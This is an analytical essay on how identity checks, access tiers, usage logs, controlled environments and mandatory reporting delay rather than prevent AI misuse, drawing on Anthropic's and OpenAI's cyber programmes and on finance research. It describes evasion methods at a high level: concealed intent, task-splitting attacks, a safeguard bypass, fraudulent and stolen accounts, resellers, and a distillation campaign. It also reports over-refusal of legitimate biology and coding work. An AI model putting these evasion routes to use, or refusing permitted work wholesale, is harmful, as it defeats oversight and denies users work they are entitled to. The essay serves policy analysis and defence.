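# Identity Checks, Activity Logging and Mandatory Reporting: Why They Delay AI Misuse Without Preventing It

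## What these safeguards are and what delaying misuse means

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI model to do harm, not an accident or a model acting against its operators' wishes. Companies that offer the most capable models train them to decline harmful requests. They also check who their users are, log what those users do, allow the riskiest abilities only in restricted settings, and sometimes must report what they find to an authority.

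JP de Mello Barreto's *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (2025), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, compares these safeguards with the US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which made banks record their customers' identities and transactions and report transactions above set thresholds. US law similarly requires online services to report any child sexual abuse material they detect. De Mello Barreto singles out two kinds of AI misuse as potentially catastrophic: getting help to make biological weapons, and getting help to attack the computer systems a country depends on. Most of the argument about these safeguards concerns those two kinds of misuse.

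### How people reach a model, and who can see them

People can get access to a model in four ways. The familiar one is a chat product such as Claude.ai or ChatGPT, where the user opens an account with the developer. Software firms more often use a programming interface (API), which lets their own programs send requests to the model, often on behalf of customers the developer never deals with. Cloud resellers such as Amazon Bedrock offer the same models to companies that already rent computing from them. Finally, some developers publish the files of what are called open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

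What the developer can see afterwards depends on how the user reaches the model. A chat product normally leaves a usage log, which is the provider's stored record of the user's prompts, the model's answers and the attached account details. Some business customers on the API have instead had zero data retention, meaning the provider keeps no copy of prompts and answers after serving them. That option is now more limited, because Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, in force since June 2026, normally requires a 30-day log for use of the company's strongest models on any platform. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a temporary exception for eligible organisations. Automated systems scan the log. Employees cannot read it by default, and a small set of approved reviewers can open a conversation only through a controlled process, for example after the scan flags it.

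When customers use a model through a cloud reseller, the company that holds the log may not be the one that built the model. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that for every earlier Claude model on Bedrock, prompts and answers had stayed inside Amazon's systems. Using Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, at first required sending them to Anthropic, but no longer does. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon's cloud division now keeps the records for these models itself, for up to 30 days, and does not pass them to the developer. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* adds that AWS staff may review traffic flagged by a classifier, and that AWS may suspend a customer who breaks the rules. A classifier is a separate model that scores a prompt or answer for risk and can block or flag it. The record of one person's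 activity can therefore be split between two companies.

Developers cannot see how people use model weights they have downloaded. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access, which developers permanently give up when they release the weights. Copies circulate, and anyone who has one can remove the safeguards. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) reach the same conclusion about biological models in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, where they find that every safeguard they review becomes unenforceable after an open release.

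This route roughly limits how long checks at the other three can delay misuse. In mid-2026 AISI found that the best open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models from four to seven months earlier. An October 2026 estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months. If that gap holds, an ability that requires an identity check today will be available without one in about half a year. It may not hold, and AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026.

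### Why the wording of a request is not enough

A dual-use request can help a defender or scientist as well as an attacker, so its wording alone does not settle whether to answer it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the clear example of "find vulnerabilities in my code". Either a programmer who wants to fix the flaws or an intruder who wants to exploit them could type this, and nothing in the sentence proves whose code it is.

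For biology, Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine designer needs the answer, but so does someone who wants to alter a virus so that the immune system misses it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that much of medicine is dual-use in this way. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

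A provider that judges such requests by content alone will refuse some honest users and help some dishonest ones, errors that Wybitul calls over-refusals and under-refusals. Moving the threshold mostly reduces one error by increasing the other. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. Two months later, in August 2026, it retrained the classifier and cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85% in its own tests. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so professional biologists still could not use the model for their main work.

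The same trade-off arises in cybersecurity. Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic responded with a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that it also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic's own tests suggest that the bypass had exposed little of value, since weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

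Stricter filtering does not fix under-refusals either, because a text-only filter has access only to what the user chose to write. Some safety systems try to infer a user's purpose from the conversation, but Wybitul objects that the user can make it all up. Wybitul proposes refusing grey-zone requests by default and unlocking them for people with verified credentials, so that an attacker would need a real biosafety certificate rather than a convincing story. The idea is sensible, but the paper's title overstates its contribution, which is a high-level proposal without a test of a working system. A credential also shows who someone is and what they are qualified to do, which is only evidence about their intentions. Chan and colleagues give the example of insiders, whose genuine authorisation lets them bypass verification and monitoring altogether.

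### Four safeguards and when each one acts

In an identity check, the provider confirms who a user or organisation is before granting access, using documents, registers or a live photo. Banks call this practice "know your customer". Passing a stricter check can give the user a higher access tier, a level of permission that unlocks more sensitive abilities. In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls, effective immediately, that barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its less restricted sibling model, Mythos 5. Anthropic lacked an identity check that could reliably show in real time which users were foreign, so it cut off all users. Public access to Fable 5 resumed only on 1 July.

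A controlled environment limits who can run a model, which devices and networks they can use, and what can leave the environment while the model is in use. Chan and colleagues recommend limits of this kind for AI agents that can operate laboratory equipment or query biological databases. They would give each agent only the permissions its job requires, isolate its tools, and have a human approve any step that affects safety.

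Much of the usage log's value comes after the use it records, when a person or program reads it. A classifier can assess a single request as it arrives, but a stateful monitor assesses a series of requests together, so it needs a stored history. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work. Each variation may look like an oddity, but the pattern is obvious when they are viewed together. Anthropic says that espionage and extortion campaigns also show up only across many requests.

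Mandatory reporting, the last of these safeguards to take effect, requires a company to tell an authority about certain events. US state laws on frontier AI call these events critical safety incidents, but define them differently. The argument for sharing such information is that a ban by one company does little on its own. As de Mello Barreto notes, a banned user can move to another developer's model, or use several from the start, without the other companies knowing about the ban.

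The four safeguards depend on one another. If nobody has checked the account holder's identity, the name in the log may be made up. Without a log, an investigator has little to work from and a company has little to report. And logging, as Chan and colleagues write, is only as useful as the processes that examine it.

Two methods can get around all four safeguards. Concealed intent means presenting a harmful purpose as a legitimate one, for example by claiming permission to test a system. Task splitting, known in research papers as a decomposition attack, means dividing a harmful task into requests that each look harmless.

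### Preventing misuse and delaying it

Saying that a safeguard "stops misuse" can mean several different things. Prevention means that the offender never gets the help, while delay means that they get it later. A safeguard can also require more money, effort or skill without blocking the offender completely. Detection means that the provider notices the attempt, perhaps while it is still going on. Tracing means that investigators can connect the harm to a person afterwards. Deterrence depends on what the offender expects, because somebody who fears that a log will lead the police to them may never begin.

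Providers mostly claim that their safeguards make misuse harder or less likely, not that they prevent it entirely. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the application form for its programme of vetted cybersecurity users, says its identity and use-case requirements "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse", but reduce the risk when combined with other safeguards. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, the prompts that trick a model past its safeguards, but claims that producing a successful one against its classifiers takes a lot of resources. For ordinary identity checks in biology, Wybitul expects the main benefits to be an audit trail for later investigation and some deterrence.

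The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), from a panel that Yoshua Bengio chairs, stated that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. The figure dates from November 2025, so it describes older models. Still, it shows why one refusal is little evidence that a person who is willing to ask again will fail, and why developers stack safeguards, an approach they call defence in depth.

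Delay can turn into prevention, but something else has to happen in the meantime. The offender may lose interest. The provider may spot the attempt and close the account. Or the people under threat may use the time, which is the use AISI has in mind when it calls the gap between closed and open models a "preparation time" for cyber defenders. If none of this happens, the harm simply arrives later. The same goes for bans, which are worth about as much as the re-entry time, the time a banned user needs to obtain another working account. A user who is back by the evening has lost an afternoon. (How long the safeguards hold people up in practice, and what that costs everyone else, is a question of measurement and comes later.)

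A month of delay probably helps defenders more against software attacks than against biological ones. Software companies can find and repair a flaw within weeks, so a month may be enough if the repair reaches users in time. Vaccines and stockpiles take longer to prepare.

### Three kinds of offender

How much a safeguard slows someone also depends on who they are. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sorts cyber offenders into three levels by intent, skill and resources. The lowest level covers opportunists and less-skilled hackers for hire, who have novice ability. The middle level covers organised crime groups, capable states and the companies that sell to them, all of which are skilled but have some limits on resources. The top level covers highly capable states. RAND, the American research organisation, uses a finer scale of five adversary operational capacities, but three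 types are enough to show the pattern.

An identity check that requires a genuine document and a day's wait may well make a casual offender give up, since they have little money or patience and perhaps only a passing wish to do harm. An organised criminal treats the check as a business expense, worth paying while the expected takings exceed it, and opens another account when one is closed. A state-backed group can wait for months, and should have little trouble with the document check because its government issues passports. Activity logs may deter the casual offender, who lives within reach of the police, but they are much less likely to deter someone whose own government ordered the work.

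The most capable states may not need a provider's models. In a later assessment covering the period to 2027, NCSC expected only highly capable states to have the money, data and expertise to use AI to its full potential in advanced cyber operations. NCSC was almost certain that most other groups would use or adapt commercial and open-source models. Safeguards on commercial models therefore obstruct a large share of offenders, but a smaller share of the most dangerous ones.

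Offenders also differ in what they gain from the model. In biology, Chan and colleagues expect lone actors to get information and troubleshooting but to remain held back by laboratory work, which still requires practical skill. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment to turn the same information into something usable. States gain less relative to what they already have, but even a modest improvement may matter more because they have the specialists and facilities to use it. The value of a month's delay therefore depends on whether it holds up a lone actor, an organised group or a state programme.

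Skill separates these three types less than it did, though money and patience still do. A complete attack, from first entry to stolen data, used to require more skill than most would-be attackers had, but that barrier is weakening. In an account of Anthropic's first year of data on hostile users, the law firm Mishcon de Reya reports evidence consistent with AI raising low-skilled offenders to the technical level of far more capable ones. The evidence on the most capable attackers is thinner, since the firm thinks the data probably understate what they are doing.

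## Identity checks and tiers of access

Opening an ordinary account with an AI company takes little more than an email address and perhaps a phone number or payment card. Companies check identity more strictly when people want a model to do work that its ordinary safeguards block. The most developed examples are in cybersecurity, where Anthropic and OpenAI each run a programme that relaxes those safeguards for vetted applicants.

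According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's public models block most cyber work. Turning defenders away along with attackers would leave vulnerabilities that attackers could find first. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reported that organisations with early access to Claude Mythos, Anthropic's strongest family of models for cyber work, found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. The number comes from Anthropic's own survey of its partners, but even a fraction of it would be a lot of vulnerabilities.

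### Applying to Anthropic's programme

The current Cyber Verification Program dates from 6 October 2026, when Anthropic merged two older schemes. One had relaxed the safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams. The other, Project Glasswing, had given Mythos to organisations that secure critical software. The merged programme has three access tiers, with these terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026):

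| Access tier | Work it permits | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and offensive tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
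| Specialized | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Penetration testing means breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points. A red team is a group that imitates an attacker for the same purpose, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw. All three tiers include the newest Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, so the tiers differ in which requests the models refuse rather than in how capable the models are.

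People often apply for access because a safeguard has interrupted them. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, the security blogger van de Meer (2026) describes how Claude Opus 5.5 stopped mid-answer during a working session and a weaker model took over. Van de Meer applied the same day, 26 September, under the older rules, and had to prove identity, then describe the intended use, supply evidence and wait for a review.

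Applicants today start with similar identity checks. An individual shows a physical government photo ID, not a photocopy, and may have to take a live selfie with a phone, which makes it harder to apply with a picture of somebody else's passport. A person applying on behalf of an organisation also gives its legal name, address and business registration number.

The applicant then describes the security work and, depending on the tier, proves it is real. Van de Meer offered a long-running technical blog and some public profiles. Anthropic asks for more for Red Team Access, and the requirements depend on the applicant. A company's own red team must document the company's security programme, name the team and its leader, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also show professional certificates, published work or a redacted test report.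 An established testing firm needs only one strong piece of evidence, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued vulnerability. A smaller firm without such evidence must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services, employ at least two certified testers, and provide a recent contract, report or client reference.

Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, for instance in a public register, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The name on the evidence must match the applicant's. These rules probably screen out more impostors than the passport check does, since a year of trading and a public record of work take a long time to fake.

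The next check is attestation, in which the applicant formally states that it meets certain conditions. Organisations seeking Defense Access attest that their staff log in with more than a password and that they replace their API keys, the codes that let software use the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026 Anthropic will require phishing-resistant login and will no longer accept long-lived keys. The higher tiers add rules on devices and networks and require background checks on staff. Anthropic's software can enforce some of these conditions by keeping a workspace inactive until its settings comply. For others, such as the background checks, Anthropic seems to rely on the applicant's word.

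Anthropic then decides on each application, and reviews every Specialized one with the US government. Anthropic can refuse applicants whose identity is not in doubt. In an October version of the programme's terms, its possible grounds for refusal included a risk that someone would divert the capabilities or compel the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic also said it takes a more cautious approach to organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

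After approval, an administrator at the organisation must, in most products, assign access to particular staff, and can add more people later without a new application. For the two higher tiers, everyone given access must belong to the team named in the application. On the smaller Team plan, Defense Access applies to every user in the organisation. One successful application can therefore give many people access to the models even though Anthropic has never seen their documents and relies on their employer to vouch for them.

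In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system with traffic), physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also prohibits any request with stated malicious intent, but people can avoid this rule by not stating their intent. Approved members remain subject to the same biology safeguards as before. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and it can remove members who serve outside customers without separate permission. Members must also normally accept data retention so that Anthropic can look for misuse after admitting them.

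In October, Anthropic aimed to answer all applications within seven business days. It now promises a quicker answer for Defense and a slower one for Red Team. It has also begun to accept applications from companies that want to build defensive products on the models, provided that their customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output.

### OpenAI's Daybreak and its hardware keys

OpenAI started its equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026, describing it as a pilot based on identity and trust. It is now called Daybreak. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported in August that the company had added two tiers, Blue and Red. According to OpenAI, Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches, and Red is for authorised penetration testing and exploit development. Individuals can apply only for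 Blue, much as Anthropic limits them to Defense Access.

The companies differ over which models the lower tier gets. Anthropic gives an approved individual its newest models with some of the safeguards relaxed. OpenAI relaxes the safeguards for Blue users on several older general models, but its newest, including GPT-6.2 Astra, have the same safeguards for Blue users as for everyone else. Red users get relaxed safeguards on the newest models too, as well as access to models specialised for cyber work. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced the latest of these in November, a model for finding exploitable vulnerabilities and developing fixes. Even a Red organisation needs separate approval to use it.

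OpenAI is also stricter about how individuals log in. Before starting the identity check, applicants must register at least two sign-in methods, including a physical security key (a small device holding a secret that nobody can copy off it). A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager does not count as a security key. OpenAI then turns off password sign-in and codes sent by email or text for that account.

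Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* distinguishes the identity check from the hardware key. In the identity check, the verification company Persona uses a government ID and other signals to connect a real person to the account. The hardware key protects the account at every later login. Without the key, a thief who phished a security researcher's password could use the account under the researcher's clean record. Biometric Update gave 1 September 2026 as the deadline for existing members to comply, but OpenAI's later terms set it at 1 October.

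Individuals can lose their approval by disabling the security settings or removing their only qualifying key. According to OpenAI, they must then fix the account, pass the identity check again and reapply, with no guarantee of success. Customer support cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. At least once, users lost access through no fault of their own, because of a technical issue in OpenAI's verification process. OpenAI removed access from the affected Blue accounts and apologised, but honest members had to apply again.

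### Matching credentials to answers

Both programmes resemble the credential scheme that Wybitul proposed in 2025, before either existed. A provider would work with experts to sort a model's possible answers into categories by subject and risk, and to decide what proof each category requires. As the model writes an answer, a classifier would assign it to a category and the system would look up the user's credentials. Depending on how well the credentials match the category's requirements, the system could give the answer, give it with closer logging and review, or refuse and tell the user which check to complete.

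Wybitul sketches how this could work for research on pathogens. Anyone could ask for basic knowledge. Protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, would require an identity check, which existing services can do for less than $2 per user. Details of viral surface proteins would require a biosafety certificate. The experts would have to divide the knowledge behind each broad danger into smaller pieces and rate each one, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention lists the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons themselves. Wybitul admits that some dangers may not divide so neatly, because harmless work may also require every piece.

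The scheme's main attraction is that it might make task splitting harder. If the provider refuses grey-zone questions by default, a person who lacks the credential for each question can no longer collect the answers by asking one innocent-looking question at a time. This works only if the classifier recognises every piece, which is difficult, and the user has no other source.

Wybitul estimates that even a crude version, which required verification for every question about pathogens, would affect only 0.85% of queries. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a system that screens prompts and answers, wrongly refused about 0.5%. But Wybitul's estimate is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about pathogens, so the burden would fall almost entirely on people who need the answers for their work, such as virologists. Some of them live in countries that do not issue certificates the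 system would recognise, and Wybitul suggests manual approval for them.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) develops the categories further, using 542 test questions that 15 specialists wrote and sorted into three groups. Under its scheme, models should refuse the 249 most dangerous questions to general users, and even researchers would need further in-depth vetting to get an answer. Another 149 questions concern dual-use research and suit a restricted model for verified scientists. The remaining 144 are harmless, or close to the boundary but safe, and models should always answer them. Providers can use the questions to test what a model will answer, but not to test whether they can tell a legitimate scientist from someone posing as one.

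A credential still does not prove intent. A biosafety certificate shows that its holder can handle dangerous organisms safely, a skill that makes a malicious holder more dangerous. A system that gives its riskiest answers only to certified people therefore also selects for those most able to use them. But few people hold such certificates, their employers know them, and many could find much of the information through their work anyway. Restricting access to them replaces a large, anonymous group of possible offenders with a small, traceable one, which seems worthwhile even though the small group will sometimes include an offender.

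In cybersecurity, verifying a user's identity doesn't establish their intent towards each new target. A penetration tester may have a real passport, employer and certificate, and have passed Anthropic's application. When the tester later asks for help breaking into a particular server, none of this shows whether the server's owner agreed. Anthropic asks red teams to confirm that someone authorises each test, and OpenAI's terms forbid testing systems without explicit permission. Both conditions depend largely on the user's honesty after approval.

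### False, stolen and resold accounts

Everything so far assumes the person using an account is the one who passed the identity check. People evade the check by opening accounts with false details, taking over or borrowing real accounts, or buying access from an intermediary.

False accounts are easy to open where sign-up checks are weak. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, reports on an investigation by the threat intelligence team at Okta, which sells login systems. At one AI video company that offered free trials, the team counted more than 105,000 automated sign-up attempts in a month from 251 internet addresses. Many used throwaway email addresses. The motive was mostly money, since fraudsters collect free credits and resell access they have bought, but an attacker could use an account opened this way just as well.

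Stronger identity checks have created a market for services that get around them. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, a summary of a report by the think tank ChinaTalk, describes a trade in American models for users in mainland China, where the developers do not officially offer them. It lists businesses that open accounts in bulk, others that supply phone numbers to pass sign-up checks, and brokers who create fake credentials. The trade also reportedly exploits people who provide their biometric data. A live selfie shows only that a real person was present for the check, not whether that person then handed the account to someone else. The report relies largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence, and some of its claims lack independent confirmation, so it is better evidence that these services exist than of how common they are.

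Account theft avoids the identity check because the rightful owner has already passed it. Okta's team examined a collection of stolen data, released in August 2026, from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries. It contained thousands of unexpired session tokens for major technology and AI companies and dozens of working API keys. A session token keeps a user logged in, so a thief who has one can use the account without logging in. A hardware key doesn't prevent this, because it protects only the login. Under Anthropic's rule on replacing API keys, a stolen key stops working within a week.

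Owners may notice the theft only when the bill arrives. Kirk mentions a software architect charged $25,000 for unauthorised use and an organisation billed nearly $1 million. Theft also makes the usage log less reliable as evidence. If the thief commits a crime with the account, investigators who follow the records will reach the victim first.

Offenders can reach a model through a reseller, which forwards their requests through one of its own accounts and passes the answers back. The provider sees the reseller's account and has no direct knowledge of the customer. Okta's team examined one such service that had nearly 900 active users. Customers take a risk, because the reseller can record their requests and sell the logs, or secretly give them a weaker model than the one they paid for.

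Both cyber programmes try to close this route. OpenAI bans members from reselling access, passing it on or building it into a product for others. Anthropic requires separate approval for every service that a member offers to customers. The companies can remove a reseller for breaking these rules, but they first have to discover the reselling.

The best-documented case combines false accounts with resale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, or roughly 670 per account. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. The developers reached Claude through commercial proxy services, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts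 at once. When Anthropic banned an account, the service replaced it. The service also mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers, which made the pattern harder to see.

The purpose was distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another to copy its abilities. The figures therefore show how account checks fail, but they do not measure the harm that followed. Planning a network intrusion would take far fewer than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic argues that the copied models would probably lack safeguards and could later help attackers. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about what other people will do with other models.

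The accounts had not passed the stricter checks of the cyber programmes either. Anthropic published the figures about two months before it began offering trusted cyber access, so they are weak evidence of how well Red Team Access would keep out the same network. Special status does seem to attract fraud, however. Anthropic said fraudsters most commonly exploited educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up organisations, and that it had strengthened verification for all of them.

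### A test from finance

Banks and related businesses have checked identities for decades, so finance has better evidence on whether such checks happen in practice. Some of it comes from an experiment on shell companies, which have no real business but can hold bank accounts and property. International rules require the agents who form these companies to find out who really owns them. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether agents follow this rule by posing as customers and asking for companies whose owners nobody could trace.

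The researchers invented 21 consultants, each with a common name from his home country. Posing as these consultants, they emailed agents around the world to ask what a company would cost and which identity documents they would need. Some consultants came from countries with little corruption, while others had profiles that should have worried an agent, such as that of a government procurement official from a corrupt country. The researchers assigned the profiles at random to see whether agents treated risky customers more carefully.

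A later paper, *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022), reports the results of the first round. Of 7,146 approaches to almost 3,800 agents, 4,365 got no reply and 747 were refused. In 1,418 cases the agent asked for photo identification, though about half of those did not insist on an authenticated copy. In the remaining 616, or 22% of the replies, the agent was willing to form the company without any identification. A customer who wanted an untraceable company would have needed to approach about 11 agents on average.

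Untraceable companies were easier to get in the rich countries of the OECD than in offshore financial centres, though one might have expected the opposite. Customers had to approach only about 10 agents in OECD countries to get one, compared with more than 25 in offshore centres. In the United States most agents never answered, but over 40% of those who did asked for no identification.

The agents also responded little to risk. *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies* (Zimmerman) reports that, outside the United States, agents made offers without requiring identification in 8.7% of approaches from the low-risk customer and 8.9% from the customer with the corruption profile. The rate fell to 5.4% for a profile suggesting links to terrorism, but agents mostly reacted to that profile by not replying, and they were less likely to ask for proper documents. When the researchers later approached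 banks for corporate accounts, *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) again found little or no difference in how high-risk and low-risk customers were treated.

Stricter rules over the following decade did not obviously help. In 2020 and 2021 the researchers made about 5,400 further approaches, and the share of agents willing to skip identification was 10%, up from 8.7%. The two rounds involved different agents, so the increase is weak evidence that compliance declined, though better evidence against any large improvement.

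The comparison with AI has limits. Thousands of small firms set up companies for customers, and each earns a fee from the customer it is supposed to question. Only a few companies sell the most capable AI models, and they design their own checks and can watch what a customer does afterwards. The experiment also measured whether agents asked for documents, not whether they would have spotted a forgery. But in both cases, a customer who is refused can try elsewhere. Someone turned away by ten careful agents can still get a company from a careless one, and a person looking for an AI model can try other developers, resellers and platforms until one lets them in.

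When AI companies check a business, a registration number shows that the company exists, but not necessarily who controls it. Findley and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that the British register accepted declarations of ownership without proof, and that one entry named a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven. This is a good reason for Anthropic to ask smaller testing firms for a year of registration, certified staff and evidence of real clients, in addition to a registration number.

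### Why check identities at all?

Despite these failures, I think identity checks can hinder dishonest users too, and the February campaigns partly show how. Anthropic could describe those campaigns in such detail because it had linked the accounts behind them. The accounts it attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent their traffic in coordinated patterns. Anthropic used technical data attached to their requests to trace them to specific researchers, and in Moonshot's case the data matched the public profiles of senior staff. It did this with accounts that had given false details. Verified names, documents and business records would give an investigator more to connect, and one confirmed offender could expose others who used the same company or card.

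The link can come early enough to be useful, though not always in time to stop the abuse. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. But when Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Checks also make a ban harder to evade. A banned user can open a second account in minutes if all it requires is an email address. If it requires a passport, a face scan and a hardware key, the user needs another person's identity or help, and getting either takes time and leaves a victim or witness who may complain. Stricter checks should therefore make banned users take longer to return, at least those who cannot go to a reseller. According to Kirk, Okta's team had not yet seen passkeys used in any of the sign-up fraud it tracks. This is somewhat encouraging, but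 it may only mean that fraudsters currently have enough easier targets.

Casual offenders are probably the people the checks stop most often. Nobody can count how many give up, though, because an offender who abandons an application form looks the same as anyone else who abandons one.

Identity checks also protect better against abuse that needs many accounts than against abuse that needs only one. A network of 20,000 accounts becomes very expensive if every account needs its own document, face and key, so strict checks could seriously damage the business of copying models in bulk. But a person who wants to break into one company needs only one account, and can get past the check with a stolen session, a willing friend, or a job at a firm that has already passed.

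## Controlled environments for the most capable models

After admitting a user, a provider can still confine the work to a controlled environment. In cybersecurity, the model usually runs in a data centre and customers send it requests over a network. The provider can restrict which people, devices and networks have access, which systems a user may test, and who reads the model's raw answers.

OpenAI's figures give an idea of what the restrictions hold back. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model available only to Red organisations. The Stack reported that it completed 95% of requests for advanced attack techniques, such as combining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5%, or 2% for someone with Blue access, so passing the lower tier's checks made almost no difference for this kind of work.

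### People, devices and networks

Anthropic enforces its limits of 75 and 25 approved users fairly strictly. In its developer console, every administrator of the organisation counts towards the limit, and an organisation that exceeds it loses the special access in all its workspaces until it removes someone. Both higher tiers require staff to use company accounts on devices the organisation controls, with outbound network controls that limit where a computer can send data. Specialized Access also requires malware protection and single sign-on, a central login that lets an employer cut off a departing employee everywhere at once.

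OpenAI also requires single sign-on for Red organisations. Its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* explains that, by default, GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from approved internet addresses. A thief with a stolen key would therefore have to send requests from one of those addresses, though an intruder already inside the customer's network might manage that. Administrators must switch on the relaxed safeguards for particular projects or groups of staff, and everyone else in the organisation keeps the ordinary ones.

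Much less of this applies to Anthropic's lowest tier. An independent researcher can use Defense Access on a personal subscription, and Anthropic does not list controlled devices or outbound network controls among that tier's requirements.

The limits on which systems a user may test are mostly contractual. Anthropic's basic approval covers an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, as well as independent work for bug bounties (rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws). Like the rules on permission for each test, these limits depend largely on the user's honesty.

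### Prompting the model or receiving its results

A provider can also let people benefit from a model without letting them talk to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards harm. Someone who receives only a security alert or a suggested fix has far less chance to do that.

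Anthropic applies this idea by distinguishing three kinds of service a member might offer outsiders. OpenAI's simpler rules limit Daybreak to a customer's internal security work.

| Arrangement | Who directs the model | What the customer receives | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The organisation's approved staff | No outside customer | Allowed at every tier | Allowed |
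| Managed service | The security firm's staff | Finished work that staff have reviewed | Allowed with separate approval | Not allowed |
| Constrained product | The vendor, through the product's design | Specific results, such as alerts or patches | Defense Access only, with separate approval | Not allowed |
| Unconstrained product | May include the customer | May include the model's raw answers | Not yet available | Not allowed |

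An expert who prompts the model directly can rephrase a refused request, ask follow-up questions and build on each answer. This is as useful to an attacker as it is to a penetration tester. In a managed service, the customer has to go through the tester. A customer could lie about owning the target, but would have to convince a security professional who can ask for proof and risks losing access to the model.

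In a constrained product, software takes the tester's place. Claude Security, Anthropic's own example, uses Mythos 5 to scan a customer's code. For each flaw, it returns a category, confidence and severity ratings, and a suggested fix. A person must approve every patch, and the customer cannot use the scan to prompt Mythos about anything else.

This removes only some of the help an attacker would want, because a list of serious flaws is useful even without the code to exploit them. Anthropic describes the product as a scanner for code that the customer owns, but anyone can copy open-source code that banks and hospitals also run. The attacker would still have to write the exploit by hand or with another model. A skilled person could do that quickly, while an unskilled one could fail.

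Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI allows an unconstrained product, which would give its customers something close to direct access even though Anthropic had vetted only the vendor. OpenAI's ban also covers security services that a member offers to outsiders, so a testing firm that is allowed to use Mythos on a client's network apparently cannot use Daybreak for the same job.

### Project Glasswing and the widening of access

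The best-known use of restricted access began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it publicly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Anthropic expected other developers to reach similar capabilities soon and wanted defenders to repair important software first.

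Anthropic therefore gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it for defensive work, such as finding flaws and penetration testing, on their own systems and on open-source ones. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and asked partners to share what they learned where possible.

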